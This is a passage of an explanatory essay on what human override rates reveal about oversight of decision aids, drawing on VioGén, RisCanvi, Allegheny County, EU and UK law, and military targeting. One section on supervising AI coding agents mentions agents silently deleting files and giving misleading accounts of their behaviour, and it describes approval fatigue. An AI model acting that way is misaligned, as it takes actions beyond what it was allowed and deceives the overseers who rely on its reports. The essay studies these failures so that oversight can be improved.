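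The ministry's figures on repeat violence show how hard it is to tell which ratings were wrong. About 8% of the women whom VioGén rated at negligible risk, and 14% of those it rated at low risk, reported further harm. In 2021, 45% of active cases were rated negligible risk and 42% low risk. Together, these figures suggest that about nine in every 100 women got one of the two lowest ratings and then reported more harm, though this estimate is rough because the figures cover different periods. Even if every override had raised the rating of one of these women, a 5% override rate would have left at least four of the nine with their original ratings. As with bail scores, though, later harm doesn't prove that a rating was wrong.

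The homicide data are similarly ambiguous. The New York Times found that in 55 of 98 homicides in a judicial review, VioGén had rated the woman at negligible or low risk. Those ratings accounted for 56% of the killings but 87% of active cases in 2021. On these numbers, women with higher ratings were roughly five times as likely to be killed as women with these lower ones, so the ratings do contain information, even though they missed more than half of the women who died.

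Sometimes the officer has little chance of seeing the error. Ángeles Carmona, who heads a Spanish judicial body on domestic violence, told AlgorithmWatch about a woman who reported only that her husband had stolen her car keys. She was too frightened to say anything else, and he killed her the next day. An officer who accepted a low rating in such a case would be relying on the same incomplete answers as the software.

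### Catalan prisons and RisCanvi

Prison staff in Catalonia enter information about inmates into RisCanvi, which estimates risks such as reoffending, self-harm and violence in prison. About 100 "validators" then decide whether each rating is right. Jordi Camps, a justice official, estimates in AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled* that the validators agree with the software in at least 95% of cases.

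The 95% agreement rate covers only the rating, not the decision about the prisoner. Camps says a low rating doesn't guarantee release and a high one doesn't rule it out. A validator could therefore accept a "high" rating while colleagues still granted the prisoner short leave, and the agreement rate wouldn't include that departure from what the rating suggested.

A 2014 official report gives some idea of the tool's accuracy. RisCanvi had rated 77% of the people who reoffended as medium or high risk, and 57% of those who didn't as low risk. An outside researcher calculated from the same data that 82% of its predictions of reoffending were wrong. Those three figures imply that about 11% of inmates reoffended, which gives the following picture for every 1,000:

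| RisCanvi's rating | Reoffended | Did not reoffend |
|---|---|---|
| Medium or high | 84 | 383 |
| Low | 25 | 508 |

A validator could reasonably agree with a medium or high RisCanvi rating for someone who did not go on to reoffend. People rated medium or high reoffended 18% of the time, compared with about 5% of those rated low, so they were a riskier group even though most of them did not reoffend. It is therefore too harsh to count every medium or high rating for someone who didn't reoffend, and every low rating for someone who did, as an error. By that standard, RisCanvi made 408 errors, and validators, who changed 50 ratings, must have approved at least 358 of them.

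The designers later adjusted the cut-offs to reduce false alarms. According to Martínez Cristóbal's summary of a newer audit, Dribia Data Research's *Auditoria de l'algorisme RisCanvi* (2024), the short version of the assessment missed 84% of violent reoffenders and the full version missed 72%. We can't tell from a 95% agreement rate whether validators accept too many high-risk ratings or too many low-risk ones.

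Fear of blame is a more plausible explanation here than in VioGén. Martínez Cristóbal argues that following the software protects staff from blame if a released prisoner commits a crime, much as the legislature's recommendation may have protected Kentucky's judges. His evidence comes from audits, law and sociology, so it doesn't show how many ratings the validators would have changed without that fear.

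The agreement rate leaves out prisoners who had no current rating for a validator to accept or reject. Ara's *A study warns that 80% of prisoners involved in violent incidents had* (2025) reports that 5,785 of the 7,302 prisoners involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022 had no valid assessment at the time, because staff had either not done one or let it expire.

### Changing the answer instead of the result

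Polish job centres used software from 2014 to 2019 to sort unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could get. Staff interviewed each person and entered the answers, and the software scored each one from 0 to 8, according to GISWatch, a series of reports on digital rights. Niklas reports in *Profiling the unemployed* that 2% of people ended up in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third.

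A clerk in such a system can disagree with the software without overriding it. Niklas notes that the question about a person's main obstacle to finding work had 22 possible answers. A clerk who expected the software to choose the wrong profile could have picked a different answer, and the log would then record that she accepted the result. Police officers and prison staff who fill in risk forms could do the same with a borderline item.

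The software's accuracy was also hard to establish. Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska point out in *Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* that outsiders often can't tell whether the statistics were applied correctly or the data were reliable, because access to such algorithms is restricted.

The way people work can sometimes show whether they are exercising judgment, even when the tool's accuracy is unknown. Doctors at the American health insurer Cigna reportedly spent an average of about a second on each claim they denied. If they had spent ten minutes on one claim in every 600, they would have had no time to review the other 599. The denials may have been correct under the insurance policy, but the doctors can't have judged most of them individually.

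### A fault that tested the staff in Allegheny County

Hotline staff in Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. In August 2016 the county gave them a tool that uses public records to score each case from 1 to 20. The score combines predictions of whether the authorities will later remove a child from home and whether someone will report the family again. If the removal score is 18 or more, the screen labels the investigation "mandatory", and staff need a supervisor's approval to drop the case.

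Because of a fault, the live database returned zeros for some of the tool's inputs, so the tool sometimes displayed the wrong score. The staff didn't know. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the inputs from the county's records to find the correct scores, then compared the displayed and corrected scores with what staff had done. Their data cover 11,802 reports from January 2015 to December 2017, including 19 months before the tool arrived, and exclude reports that the law required staff to investigate.

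A corrected score could include information that nobody had during the call, because some records changed as a case developed, for example when investigators identified a different suspect. De-Arteaga and colleagues think these changes mattered much less than the false zeros.

| What the screen showed | Whether it was right | Share investigated |
|---|---|---|
| A score of 11 to 15 | Too low | Almost 60% |
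| A score of 11 to 15 | Correct or too high | About 30% |
| "Mandatory" | All such cases | 66% |
| "Mandatory" | Label was wrong | 57% |

Staff were good at spotting serious cases that the tool had underrated. Among cases that should have been labeled "mandatory", they investigated about the same share whatever removal score they saw, even when it was more than 12 points too low.

Staff were worse at resisting exaggerated scores. They overrode 43% of the wrong "mandatory" labels and 34% of all "mandatory" labels, so their detection rate was 43% and their false-rejection rate was somewhat under 34%. The difference is modest, but many of the errors were small, and it's hard to tell a case that deserves a 17 from one that deserves an 18. Below the highest band of scores, staff showed little sign of correcting overestimates.

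People in other jobs may also catch errors in one direction better than in the other. De-Arteaga and colleagues cite a study of Maryland judges who received sentencing recommendations containing human mistakes. The judges tended to discount recommendations that were too harsh, but were more likely to follow ones that were too lenient for violent offences.

The Allegheny staff evidently used the tool's scores without following them blindly. They investigated about 45% of cases both before and after the tool arrived, but their choice of cases changed. Among cases with a corrected score high enough for the "mandatory" label, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%. This change suggests that they didn't avoid the tool's errors simply by ignoring it.

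Social workers' findings from family visits also supported the staff's choices. Among investigated cases with a displayed score of 11 to 15, social workers opened a welfare case for more than half of the families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others. Nobody visited the families whose cases the staff dropped, so these findings don't show how many children the staff missed.

The staff could have done all this without noticing that a score was wrong. A worker who heard something alarming on the phone could have ordered an investigation without considering whether the software was reliable. That still counts as judgment under the definition used here, because the decision depended on the merits of the case. But staff can correct individual cases without finding the fault in the software. Here they avoided many of the bad decisions that the wrong scores could have caused, while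 the software kept producing wrong scores.

De-Arteaga and colleagues suggest that staff did well partly because they could hear the call and look up the original records, where the information was correct. They had also learned to make these decisions before the tool existed, and people hired later might not do as well. The screen showed no reasons for a score. Showing the inputs might have helped staff discover the false zeros, or it might have persuaded them not to check the records.

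The difficulty of disagreeing can't by itself explain why Spanish police so rarely override VioGén. Allegheny staff needed a supervisor's permission to drop "mandatory" cases, yet they dropped a third of them. But the county's staffing limited how many cases it could investigate, so dropping one saved work, whereas raising a VioGén rating creates work. Limited resources can therefore raise the override rate in one office and lower it in another.

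The staff's overrides did not noticeably widen racial gaps, as the overrides by Kentucky's judges did. After the tool arrived, the share of cases that staff investigated fell slightly for Black children and rose slightly for white children. Among cases that should have had the "mandatory" label, the share rose for both groups, a little more for white children. Staff were no more likely to drop those cases when the family lived in a richer neighbourhood.

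### People who supervise AI agents

A person who uses an AI agent to write software may have to approve each step, such as editing a file or running a command. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who face one request after another stop paying attention to what they approve. It cites research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. If a user refuses less often for these reasons, she is overseeing the agent less carefully.

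The rate can also fall because she has found a better way to supervise. She might let the agent proceed without asking, watch what it does, and interrupt when something looks wrong. Here are three hypothetical users whose agents each attempt 1,000 actions, ten of them harmful:

| How the user supervises | Requests refused | Interruptions | Harmful actions stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clicks through every request | 2 of 1,000 | 0 | 1 |
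| Approves automatically and watches | No requests | 9 | 7 |
| Approves automatically and looks away | No requests | 0 | 0 |

The user who watches stops the most harm, even though she refuses nothing. Judged by refusals alone, she would seem less careful than the user who clicks through every request, and no different from the one who looks away.

Counting interruptions as well would help, but an interruption rate, like an override rate, means little unless we know how many harmful actions the user could have stopped. She may also interrupt just because she has changed her mind about what she wants.

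Users who watch for trouble must also be able to see it. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* warns that agents can delete files silently, give misleading accounts of their behaviour and produce information faster than people can read it. It also argues that people who rely on automation gradually lose the skills they need to step in. An experienced user who interrupts at the right moments now may therefore become worse at it after a year of rarely doing the work herself.

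Even a skilled user may interrupt too late. If she sees a bad edit a minute after the agent makes it, she can usually restore the old file, so she loses little by not approving each edit beforehand. But she can't take back private data that the agent has already sent to a stranger. A person has to be able to refuse actions like that before they happen, even if she rarely does.

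## What happens when a rate becomes a legal test or a target?

No European rule sets how often people must disagree with software, so Spanish police don't break one by accepting 95% of their software's ratings. But European and British law treat a decision differently if no human really took part in it, so regulators and courts need some way to tell when a person has approved the software's output without judging it.

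### When human approval counts in European law

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way, such as the refusal of a loan. An organisation can't avoid the restriction by having an employee sign whatever the computer produces. *How do we ensure individual rights in our AI systems*, from the UK's data protection regulator, the ICO, summarises the British and European guidance. A reviewer must weigh the recommendation, consider all the available data, and have the authority and competence to go against it. She shouldn't just apply recommendations "in a routine fashion". A reviewer who agrees with 99% of an excellent aid's recommendations could still meet all these conditions.

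In December 2023, the EU's highest court (the CJEU) relied on something like an approval rate. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. She asked how SCHUFA had scored her, but it cited trade secrecy and said its clients made the actual decisions. The CJEU (2023) ruled that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The judges relied on a German court's finding that banks refuse a loan "in almost all cases" when the score is too low.

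That finding includes no number and covers only low scores. Suppose 100 of a bank's 1,000 applicants have low scores. The bank refuses 98 of them, and it also refuses 300 of the other 900 for its own reasons. It departs from 2% of the low scores, but from 30% of all scores if a good score counts as a recommendation to lend.

The court was asking how much the score affected applicants, so it didn't need to decide whether the bank's staff were careless. A score can determine the outcome in nearly every case because it is accurate. As with Kentucky's judges, though, agreement doesn't prove influence, since the bank might have refused many of the same people anyway. The German court also worried that if only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have to explain the score and the bank wouldn't be able to.

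Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which activeMind.legal reproduces, requires that people overseeing a high-risk AI system be able to override it, stop it and "remain aware" of automation bias. It doesn't specify how often they should override the system.

These duties don't apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), adopted in July, changed the timetable, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems embedded in products. Even then, the Act won't bind a commander, because it exempts systems used exclusively for military purposes.

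Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, expect breaches of Article 14 to be hard to prove. One bad decision rarely shows that a reviewer was biased, re-enacting the reviewer's work as an experiment would be slow and expensive, and often nobody knows what the right decision was. They think courts will have to rely on expert witnesses, who might check the time stamps on decisions for signs of inattention. That method has limits, because in the 20-second reviews in Gaza the time mattered less than what the officer was checking.

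They also see a risk that the law will make reviewers too distrustful of AI recommendations. Article 14 names automation bias but not algorithm aversion, so a company that fears being blamed for automation bias may design its software to encourage algorithm aversion. The extra mistakes would harm the people affected by the decisions.

Among European regulators, the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, comes closest to using the override rate directly. Its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) advises auditors to examine how far people rely uncritically on a system, and cites police officers' 95% agreement with VioGén as an example. The EDPS accepts that this agreement may reflect trust in the tool, but thinks it raises questions about whether the officers' judgment was their own. That is a fair reading of the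 figure. The paper offers no legal interpretation, so it doesn't make 95% a legal limit for police forces.

### The British test

In the same guidance, the ICO calls the analysis of why and how often reviewers accept or reject an AI's output "a key part" of monitoring risk. If reviewers routinely agree with the AI and cannot show that they genuinely assessed its outputs, the law may treat their decisions as solely automated. Because both conditions must hold, someone who reviews an accurate aid can defend a low override rate with other evidence of genuine assessment. The ICO had already warned about routine agreement by April 2019, according to Data Protection Report's *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision-making* (2019).

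The ICO also argues in its guidance that a review may not be meaningful if the reviewer can see only the data that the system used. This test does not depend on how often the reviewer rejects recommendations, so officers who approved the Minab school from its outdated file would have failed it even if they had refused a third of their other targets.

Parliament has since put the idea into the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025* (2025), under which a decision is solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". The part of the UK's Data Protection Act headed *Automated individual decision-making* (2018) now applies the same wording to law enforcement.

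The ICO's draft *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM* (March 2026) sets out what meaningful involvement requires. A reviewer should assess the decision while she can still change it, have the authority to change it, understand the system's limits, and take the relevant data into account. She has to do this for every decision, so occasional spot checks aren't enough. The ICO tells organisations to record how the human was involved, but the draft doesn't mention override rates.

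Failing the test now has milder consequences. Erskine-Fox, in *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world*, describes the change, which took effect on 5 February 2026, as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". A company whose reviewers rubber-stamp recommendations can often continue legally if it tells people about the automated decisions and lets them contest the results, so it has less reason to pretend that its reviewers make the decisions. The ICO's *ADM impact assessment* (2026) refers to evidence that organisations apply the idea of meaningful involvement inconsistently, so many may still be unsure whether they pass the test.

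### What the Pentagon asks of commanders

The main US policy on human control of weapons is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09. Its 2023 version requires autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". People who authorise or operate these weapons must take appropriate care and follow the law of war and the rules of engagement. The directive also requires testing and training, and controls that operators can readily understand.

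The directive doesn't require commanders to record how many recommendations they refuse, so a commander could comply with it without anyone being able to calculate her override rate. Because it is a policy about weapons, it also may not cover software that only recommends targets for people to attack by other means.

### How the rate can move while the reviewer stays the same

If a regulator or a general did start to judge people by their override rates, there would be many ways to change the number without improving anyone's judgment. Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. A reviewer spots 40 of the errors and never doubts a good recommendation. In every row below she is equally good at spotting errors:

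| What changes | Overrides | Recommendations reviewed | Override rate | Missed errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 1,000 | 4% | 10 |
| The office adds 3,000 obvious cases, all correct | 40 | 4,000 | 1% | 10 |
| The software withholds its 100 weakest recommendations, 40 of them wrong | 8 | 900 | 0.9% | 2 |
| She also makes trivial edits to 60 good recommendations | 100 | 1,000 | 10% | 10 |
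| She drops half her objections to avoid paperwork | 20 | 1,000 | 2% | 30 |

She missed the fewest errors when her rate was lowest, because the software had removed most of its mistakes before she saw them. It also withheld 60 good recommendations, which may matter. The highest rate comes from changes that improved nothing, such as moving a strike by five minutes. The surveillance court faced the same problem and left typographical corrections out of its count.

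The last row is the most worrying because the rule it describes is common. Reviewers must give reasons for rejecting a recommendation but not for accepting it. Spanish police who use VioGén work under this rule, and the campaign group Privacy International has complained about the same rule in a UK Home Office tool that recommends action in immigration cases.

There is a good argument for asking reviewers to explain their overrides, since developers can't fix a fault that nobody describes. The ICO's *Human review*, a toolkit for auditors, recommends a log of overrides "including the reasons why". But a tired reviewer who has to write a paragraph for each override will accept some recommendations she doubts. The ICO's main guidance avoids this by asking that reviewers be trained to explain acceptances as well as rejections. That makes the burden more equal, though reviewers can still paste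 "I agree with the assessment" every time they accept a recommendation.

The EDPS reports that some local managers in Poland's job centres discouraged or banned overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. An override rate near zero in such an office is evidence of the manager's pressure rather than the clerks' agreement with the recommendations. Clerks who disagreed had an incentive to change an applicant's answers instead of recording an override.

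Pressure to work quickly has the same effect. From 2016 to 2019, Australia's Robodebt system compared welfare claimants' reported income with tax records and generated debt notices. Employees were formally responsible for checking the notices, but many processed them without a proper review, partly because performance targets rewarded the number of notices issued over their accuracy. A commander would face similar pressure if her superiors counted targets struck per day and asked her to account for each delay.

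People may also go along with a bad recommendation because it suits their employer. The EDPS describes a study of 1,400 professionals in hiring and lending, some of whom received recommendations from an AI designed to reduce bias and others from one that wasn't. They were no more likely to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and generally put the company's interests ahead of fairness. A company comparing the two systems' override rates would probably have seen little sign that one was biased.

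### What a quota would do

None of these rules sets a quota for overrides, but a government might be tempted to set one to prove that its officers are in control. Suppose it requires reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations, and the aid is wrong 1% of the time. Of every 1,000 recommendations, ten are wrong and the reviewer has to override at least 50. Even if she finds all ten errors, she must also reject at least 40 correct recommendations, which matches the minimum of 5% − 1% = 4% given by the bound derived earlier.

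That is the best case. Here is how it compares with some others:

| Reviewer | Overrides | Errors caught | Correct recommendations rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careful, with no quota | 9 | 9 | 0 |
| Perfect, with the quota | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| Careful, then fills the quota at random | 50 | about 9 | about 41 |
| Rejects 50 at random without reading anything | 50 | about 0.5 | about 49.5 |

The last three reviewers all meet the quota exactly, so the government couldn't tell them apart by their rates. The careful reviewer without a quota would look the least vigilant.

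If the quota somehow led the careful reviewer to catch every error, she would catch one more error and reject 40 more correct recommendations. The extra rejections would be worthwhile only if approving a wrong target did more than 40 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The result would be far worse if she filled the quota at random, because her 41 extra rejections would have only about a 4% chance of catching the remaining error.

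In practice she would probably make trivial edits. If any change of timing counts as an override, she can approve every target she considers sound and delay 41 of the strikes by a few minutes. This does much less damage than cancelling them, but it fills the log with overrides that don't reflect any disagreement. Anyone who later tried to learn from her nine real objections would have to find them among 50 overrides.

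### Why the rate is still worth watching

An override rate takes almost no effort to collect, because software that requires an approval usually records the decision anyway. Re-examining a sample of decisions takes experts many hours. It makes sense to use the override rate to decide where experts should spend that time, as long as nobody treats the rate as conclusive.

A sudden change in the override rate is one good reason to investigate. Suppose an officer reviews 500 recommendations a month and normally overrides 5% of them, or about 25. If the cases are independent and her usual rate hasn't changed, the probability of five or fewer overrides in a month is roughly one in a million. After a month with only five, she may have stopped reading the recommendations, but the aid may also have improved, or someone upstream may have started to filter its output. A supervisor can often find out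 which by asking what changed that month.

The alarm works much less well when overrides are normally rare. An officer who normally overrides 1% of recommendations would make about five overrides a month, but in about one month in eight she would make two or fewer by chance. At the near-zero rates that worry critics of military AI, a supervisor would need many months of records to notice that an officer had stopped checking.

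Comparing reviewers can be more informative than following one reviewer over time. Suppose two officers each receive 1,000 recommendations, assigned at random from the same queue, and one overrides 40 while the other overrides two. The aid's error rate can't explain the gap, because on average both officers saw the same share of errors. The first officer may catch more errors, reject more good recommendations, or both. Her override rate doesn't show which. The bail judges who beat the risk score overrode it about as often as their colleagues did. Somebody should therefore read both officers' files. If the cases weren't assigned at random, the gap may only mean that one officer handles harder targets.

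A fixed threshold for these comparisons would be unreliable with small numbers. Laux and Ruschemeier give the example of a hiring software provider that treats a selection rate for women below 80% of the rate for men as a sign of unfairness. If a company interviews four of ten men and three of ten women, the ratio is 75% and the process fails, although interviewing one more woman would have made the rates equal. The company might reasonably review the seven candidates and conclude that the process was fair, just as a supervisor might review an officer's approvals and find nothing wrong.

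If supervisors punish the officer with the lowest override rate, her colleagues will learn to move a few more strikes by five minutes to raise their own rates, and a low rate will become less useful as a warning.

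## What records would make an override rate informative?

An override rate is much easier to interpret if the software also records how the reviewer reached each decision, and if other people later check a sample of her approvals. *Just AI Governance and the Forbidden-Boundary Principle* (2026) recommends examining rejection rates alongside the reasons for rejection, the time reviewers spent, their training, and reviews of individual cases. Any of these records can mislead if read alone.

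### Her own answer, before the advice

The most useful addition is the reviewer's own decision, logged before she sees the aid's, because it shows whether the advice changed her mind. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) proposes a screen that hides the AI's output until the accountant has entered a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100. A headquarters could similarly withhold the recommendation until the commander has read the intelligence file and recorded a decision.

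Recording a reviewer's first answer, before she sees the AI's, is also useful when the advice is a number, such as an estimate of civilian deaths, because it shows how far the advice moved her answer. In *Stuck on Suggestions*, pathology experts gave almost equal weight to their own first estimates and the AI's when making their final estimates. The AI's estimates seemed to influence them more under time pressure.

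The first answer a commander enters, before seeing the recommendation, may be wrong, and once committed to it she may reject good advice. A hurried commander could also enter "strike" every time just to unlock the recommendation.

Asking for a first answer can also change the behaviour it is meant to measure. In *Thinking Twice* (2026), an experiment with 130 people, those who had to attempt a task before consulting generative AI did better and sent the AI more prompts than those who had it from the start. That is a good reason to ask for first answers, but results from officers who give them may not apply to officers who don't.

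The benefit isn't certain either. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment on predicting re-arrests, they found that people who answered first sided with the AI at a rate closer to the ideal, but were slightly worse at choosing when to do so.

### Measures of appropriate reliance

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, use first answers to calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) measures how often people accept a correction when they need one, and relative self-reliance (RSR) measures how often they resist bad advice when they were right:

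RAIR = times she was wrong, the aid was right and she switched ÷ all times she was wrong and the aid was right

RSR = times she was right, the aid was wrong and she kept her answer ÷ all times she was right and the aid was wrong

Both rates leave out cases in which her first answer matched the aid's, because nobody can tell whether she then relied on the aid or on her own judgment.

Suppose an aid makes 1,000 recommendations, 50 of them wrong. Officer A and Officer B each initially agree with 880, including ten of the wrong ones. In the other 120 cases, the aid is right 80 times and the officer 40 times. Officer A switches to the aid's answer in 60 of the 80 cases where the aid is right and holds firm in 20 of the 40 where it is wrong. Officer B switches in 70 of the 80 and holds firm in 30 of the 40. Both officers override the aid 40 times.

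Guo and colleagues measure reliance as the share of disagreements in which someone sides with the AI. For both officers, this is 80 ÷ 120, or 67%. To find the ideal score, suppose the officers had a fresh report from a trusted source in 40 of the 120 disagreements, and were right in 30 of those but only ten of the other 80. The ideal policy is to trust the officer when she has a report and the aid when she doesn't, which gives 970 correct decisions, compared with 950 from always following the aid.

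Guo and colleagues' two losses, from siding with the aid at the wrong rate and in the wrong cases, are then:

reliance loss = (R − Rᵐ) ÷ (R − R₀)

discrimination loss = (Rᵐ − B) ÷ (R − R₀)

R is the ideal score (97% here), and R₀ is the score from always following whichever of the two is better alone (95%). B is the officer's actual score. Rᵐ is the best possible score for someone who sides with the aid exactly as often as she does.

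| | Officer A | Officer B |
|---|---|---|
| Override rate | 4% | 4% |
| Reliance level | 67% | 67% |
| RAIR | 75% | 88% |
| RSR | 50% | 75% |
| Final accuracy | 95% | 97% |
| Reliance loss | 0% | 0% |
| Discrimination loss | 100% | 0% |

Officer A sided with the aid as often as she should have, but in the wrong cases, so her work added nothing to the aid's accuracy. Guo and colleagues found a milder version of this in an experiment with law-school admission questions. The original researchers suspected that people relied on the AI too much. People sided with it more often than was ideal, but this hurt their performance very little. Most of their shortfall came from siding with it on the wrong questions, so simply telling them to trust the AI less would have done little good.

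Schemmer and colleagues' two rates are also easy to misread on their own. In their experiment, 199 people judged whether hotel reviews were fake, and the researchers chose reviews so that the AI's advice was wrong half the time. Without explanations from the AI, participants had an RSR of 72%, which Schemmer and colleagues took as evidence that participants could recognise wrong advice. But their RAIR was only 30%. They abandoned a right answer for bad advice 28% of the time and a wrong answer for good advice 30% of the time, so the quality of the advice made almost no difference to whether they switched. When the AI highlighted the words behind its answer, the figures were 31% and 39%, which suggests some discernment.

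Leaving out cases where the officer's first answer matched the aid's is reasonable for studying influence, but it hides some dangerous mistakes. Officers A and B both approved the ten targets that they and the aid had got wrong together. With those targets included, A caught 40% of the aid's errors and B caught 60%, compared with RSRs of 50% and 75%. Researchers haven't settled how to treat such cases. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, ten used an approach that counts them as over-reliance, ten followed Schemmer and colleagues in excluding them, and two used a scheme that calls them "detrimental reliance". A military should report both the RSR and the detection rate, because the people in the building die whether or not the officer made the same mistake before seeing the aid's answer. It should also be wary of borrowing benchmarks from these experiments, because 20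 of the 22 used novices.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) suggests that reliance may be excessive if people accept an aid's advice more often than the aid is right. This test would flag both officers, who accept 96% of recommendations from an aid that is right 95% of the time, even though Officer B could not have done better. Both officers easily pass another test in the paper, which is harder to fail because it flags people only if they accept wrong suggestions more often than right ones.

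*Explaining and Improving Information Complementarities in Multi-Agent Decision-making* (2025) extends Guo and colleagues' approach by measuring how much useful information each party's decisions contain. In one experiment, the AI's predictions provided about 65% of the possible value, and people's unaided decisions provided about 15%. The decisions of people who had seen the AI's predictions provided only 30%, so these people failed to use more than half of the value in the predictions.

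Accuracy can also stay the same while people's standards fall. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) found that people who received recommendations were about as accurate overall as people using a different design, but needed less evidence before they decided. Experts were affected too. A commander whose results look unchanged after a new aid is introduced may be approving targets on weaker evidence than before.

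### Which recommendations she overrides

Many aids attach a confidence level to each recommendation. If low-confidence recommendations are wrong more often, a reviewer who judges each one on its merits should usually override them more often too.

Suppose an aid makes 800 high-confidence recommendations, eight of them wrong, and 200 low-confidence ones, 30 of them wrong. Two more officers each override 20 of the 1,000:

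| | High confidence | Low confidence | Overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officer C's overrides | 16 | 4 | 2% |
| Officer D's overrides | 4 | 16 | 2% |

The totals alone show only that each officer missed at least 18 of the 38 errors. The split shows that Officer C missed at least 26, because she overrode only four recommendations in a group that contained 30 errors. She also refused at least eight good high-confidence recommendations.

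Officer D looks better, but she may be reading the confidence label instead of the files. If so, withholding the software's lowest-confidence recommendations could replace her review. Confidence labels also fail to reveal some errors, since an aid can assign high confidence to a recommendation about a building that its database mislabels.

Splitting the rate by difficulty has a similar purpose, but someone must first decide which targets are hard, preferably before anyone knows the results of the strikes. The age of the imagery and the number of independent sources would be reasonable criteria. A low override rate on hard targets is a warning sign. *Neither Replacement nor Panacea* cites several studies in which people relied too much on AI when tasks were harder.

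If two officers review the same files without conferring, their results can be used to estimate how many errors both missed. Suppose Officer C finds 12 errors that investigators later confirm, Officer D finds ten, and six appear on both lists. Officer D found half of Officer C's 12, so her ten are probably about half of all the errors, and the total is about 20. Together they found 16, so they both missed about four. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in much the same way. The estimate will be too low if the officers tend to miss the same errors, and it can't include errors that neither could have seen in the file.

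### Evidence opened, time spent and reasons given

A log of which files a reviewer opened can expose rubber-stamping, because she can't have judged the contents of a file she never opened. The log is weaker evidence that she did use judgment, because someone can open a photograph without studying it. It can also wrongly suggest that a commander rubber-stamped a recommendation when he had learned the same facts from a spoken briefing.

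*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* proposes looking for patterns in these logs. It is a worrying sign if review time falls while the approval rate stays constant, or if review time doesn't rise when cases get more complex. The paper also suggests checking whether reviewers ask for more information when the stakes are higher. These patterns are more informative than a single average, such as 20 seconds per target, because they show whether reviewers adjust their effort to the case. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) similarly argues for studying how people work with AI as well as their final answers.

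*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* acknowledges that such monitoring is also workplace surveillance. Employers could reuse the data to grade performance. An officer who knows that her superiors track how long she spends on each file can leave it open while she does something else.

Written reasons are most useful when they name a fact that someone else can check, such as "The March photograph shows a playground" rather than "insufficient confidence." Like the ICO, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that reviewers explain their agreements as well as their disagreements. To save time, the software could require a reason for only a random tenth of approvals. A reason written after the advice appears may only repeat it, so inspectors should give more weight to evidence that the reviewer listed with her first answer.

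### An audit of the approvals

These records don't show how many approvals were wrong. To estimate that, a military has to draw a random sample of approvals and have other people decide each case again. These auditors should not know what the aid recommended or what the commander decided, and they should have sources the commander didn't use.

Suppose a commander reviews 2,000 recommendations and rejects 20. Auditors re-examine all 20 rejections and conclude that 14 were right. They also re-examine 200 of her 1,980 approvals and find six wrong, which is 3%. If the sample is typical:

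Missed errors = 1,980 × 3% ≈ 59

All the aid's errors = 59 + 14 = 73

Aid's error rate = 73 ÷ 2,000 ≈ 3.7%

Detection rate = 14 ÷ 73 ≈ 19%

False-rejection rate = 6 ÷ 1,927 ≈ 0.3%

Her override rate of 1% is now informative. Her refusals were right 70% of the time, compared with about 4% if she had refused targets at random. But she still lets through about four out of five wrong targets.

Signal detection theory can show whether she is bad at seeing errors or just reluctant to act on her doubts. Peh and colleagues give the standard formulas, in which H is the detection rate, FA is the false-rejection rate and Φ⁻¹ converts a proportion into standard deviations on a bell curve:

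d′ = Φ⁻¹(H) − Φ⁻¹(FA)

c = −½ [Φ⁻¹(H) + Φ⁻¹(FA)]

Her sensitivity, d′, is about 1.9, which is respectable. Her threshold, c, is about 1.8, where zero would mean she favoured neither approval nor refusal. So her main problem is that she refuses only when she is very doubtful. If she acted on milder doubts and caught half of the errors, she would stop about 23 more wrong strikes but also refuse about 54 more correct targets. Whether that would be better depends on how much worse a wrong approval is than a wrong refusal.

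The formulas fail when a rate is exactly 0% or 100%, which often happens in small samples. Peh and colleagues use a standard fix that adds half a case to the numerator and one to the denominator, so catching four errors out of four counts as 4.5 out of 5, or 90%.

The sample of 200 leaves plenty of uncertainty. The 95% confidence interval for six wrong approvals in 200 runs from 1.1% to 6.4%:

| Share of approvals that are wrong | Missed errors | Aid's error rate | Detection rate |
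|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1% | 22 | 1.8% | 39% |
| 3.0% | 59 | 3.7% | 19% |
| 6.4% | 127 | 7.0% | 10% |

Even at the favourable end, she misses three errors in five. Auditing 800 approvals and finding 24 wrong would narrow the range for her detection rate to roughly 14% to 27%. If the auditors had instead found no errors in 200 approvals, up to about 1.5% of her approvals could still be wrong, and her detection rate could be anywhere from about 32% to 100%.

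Planted errors can supplement an audit. Ghanem proposes dividing the reviewer's miss rate on the aid's own errors by her miss rate on planted ones. A ratio above one would show that she and the aid tend to fail on the same cases.

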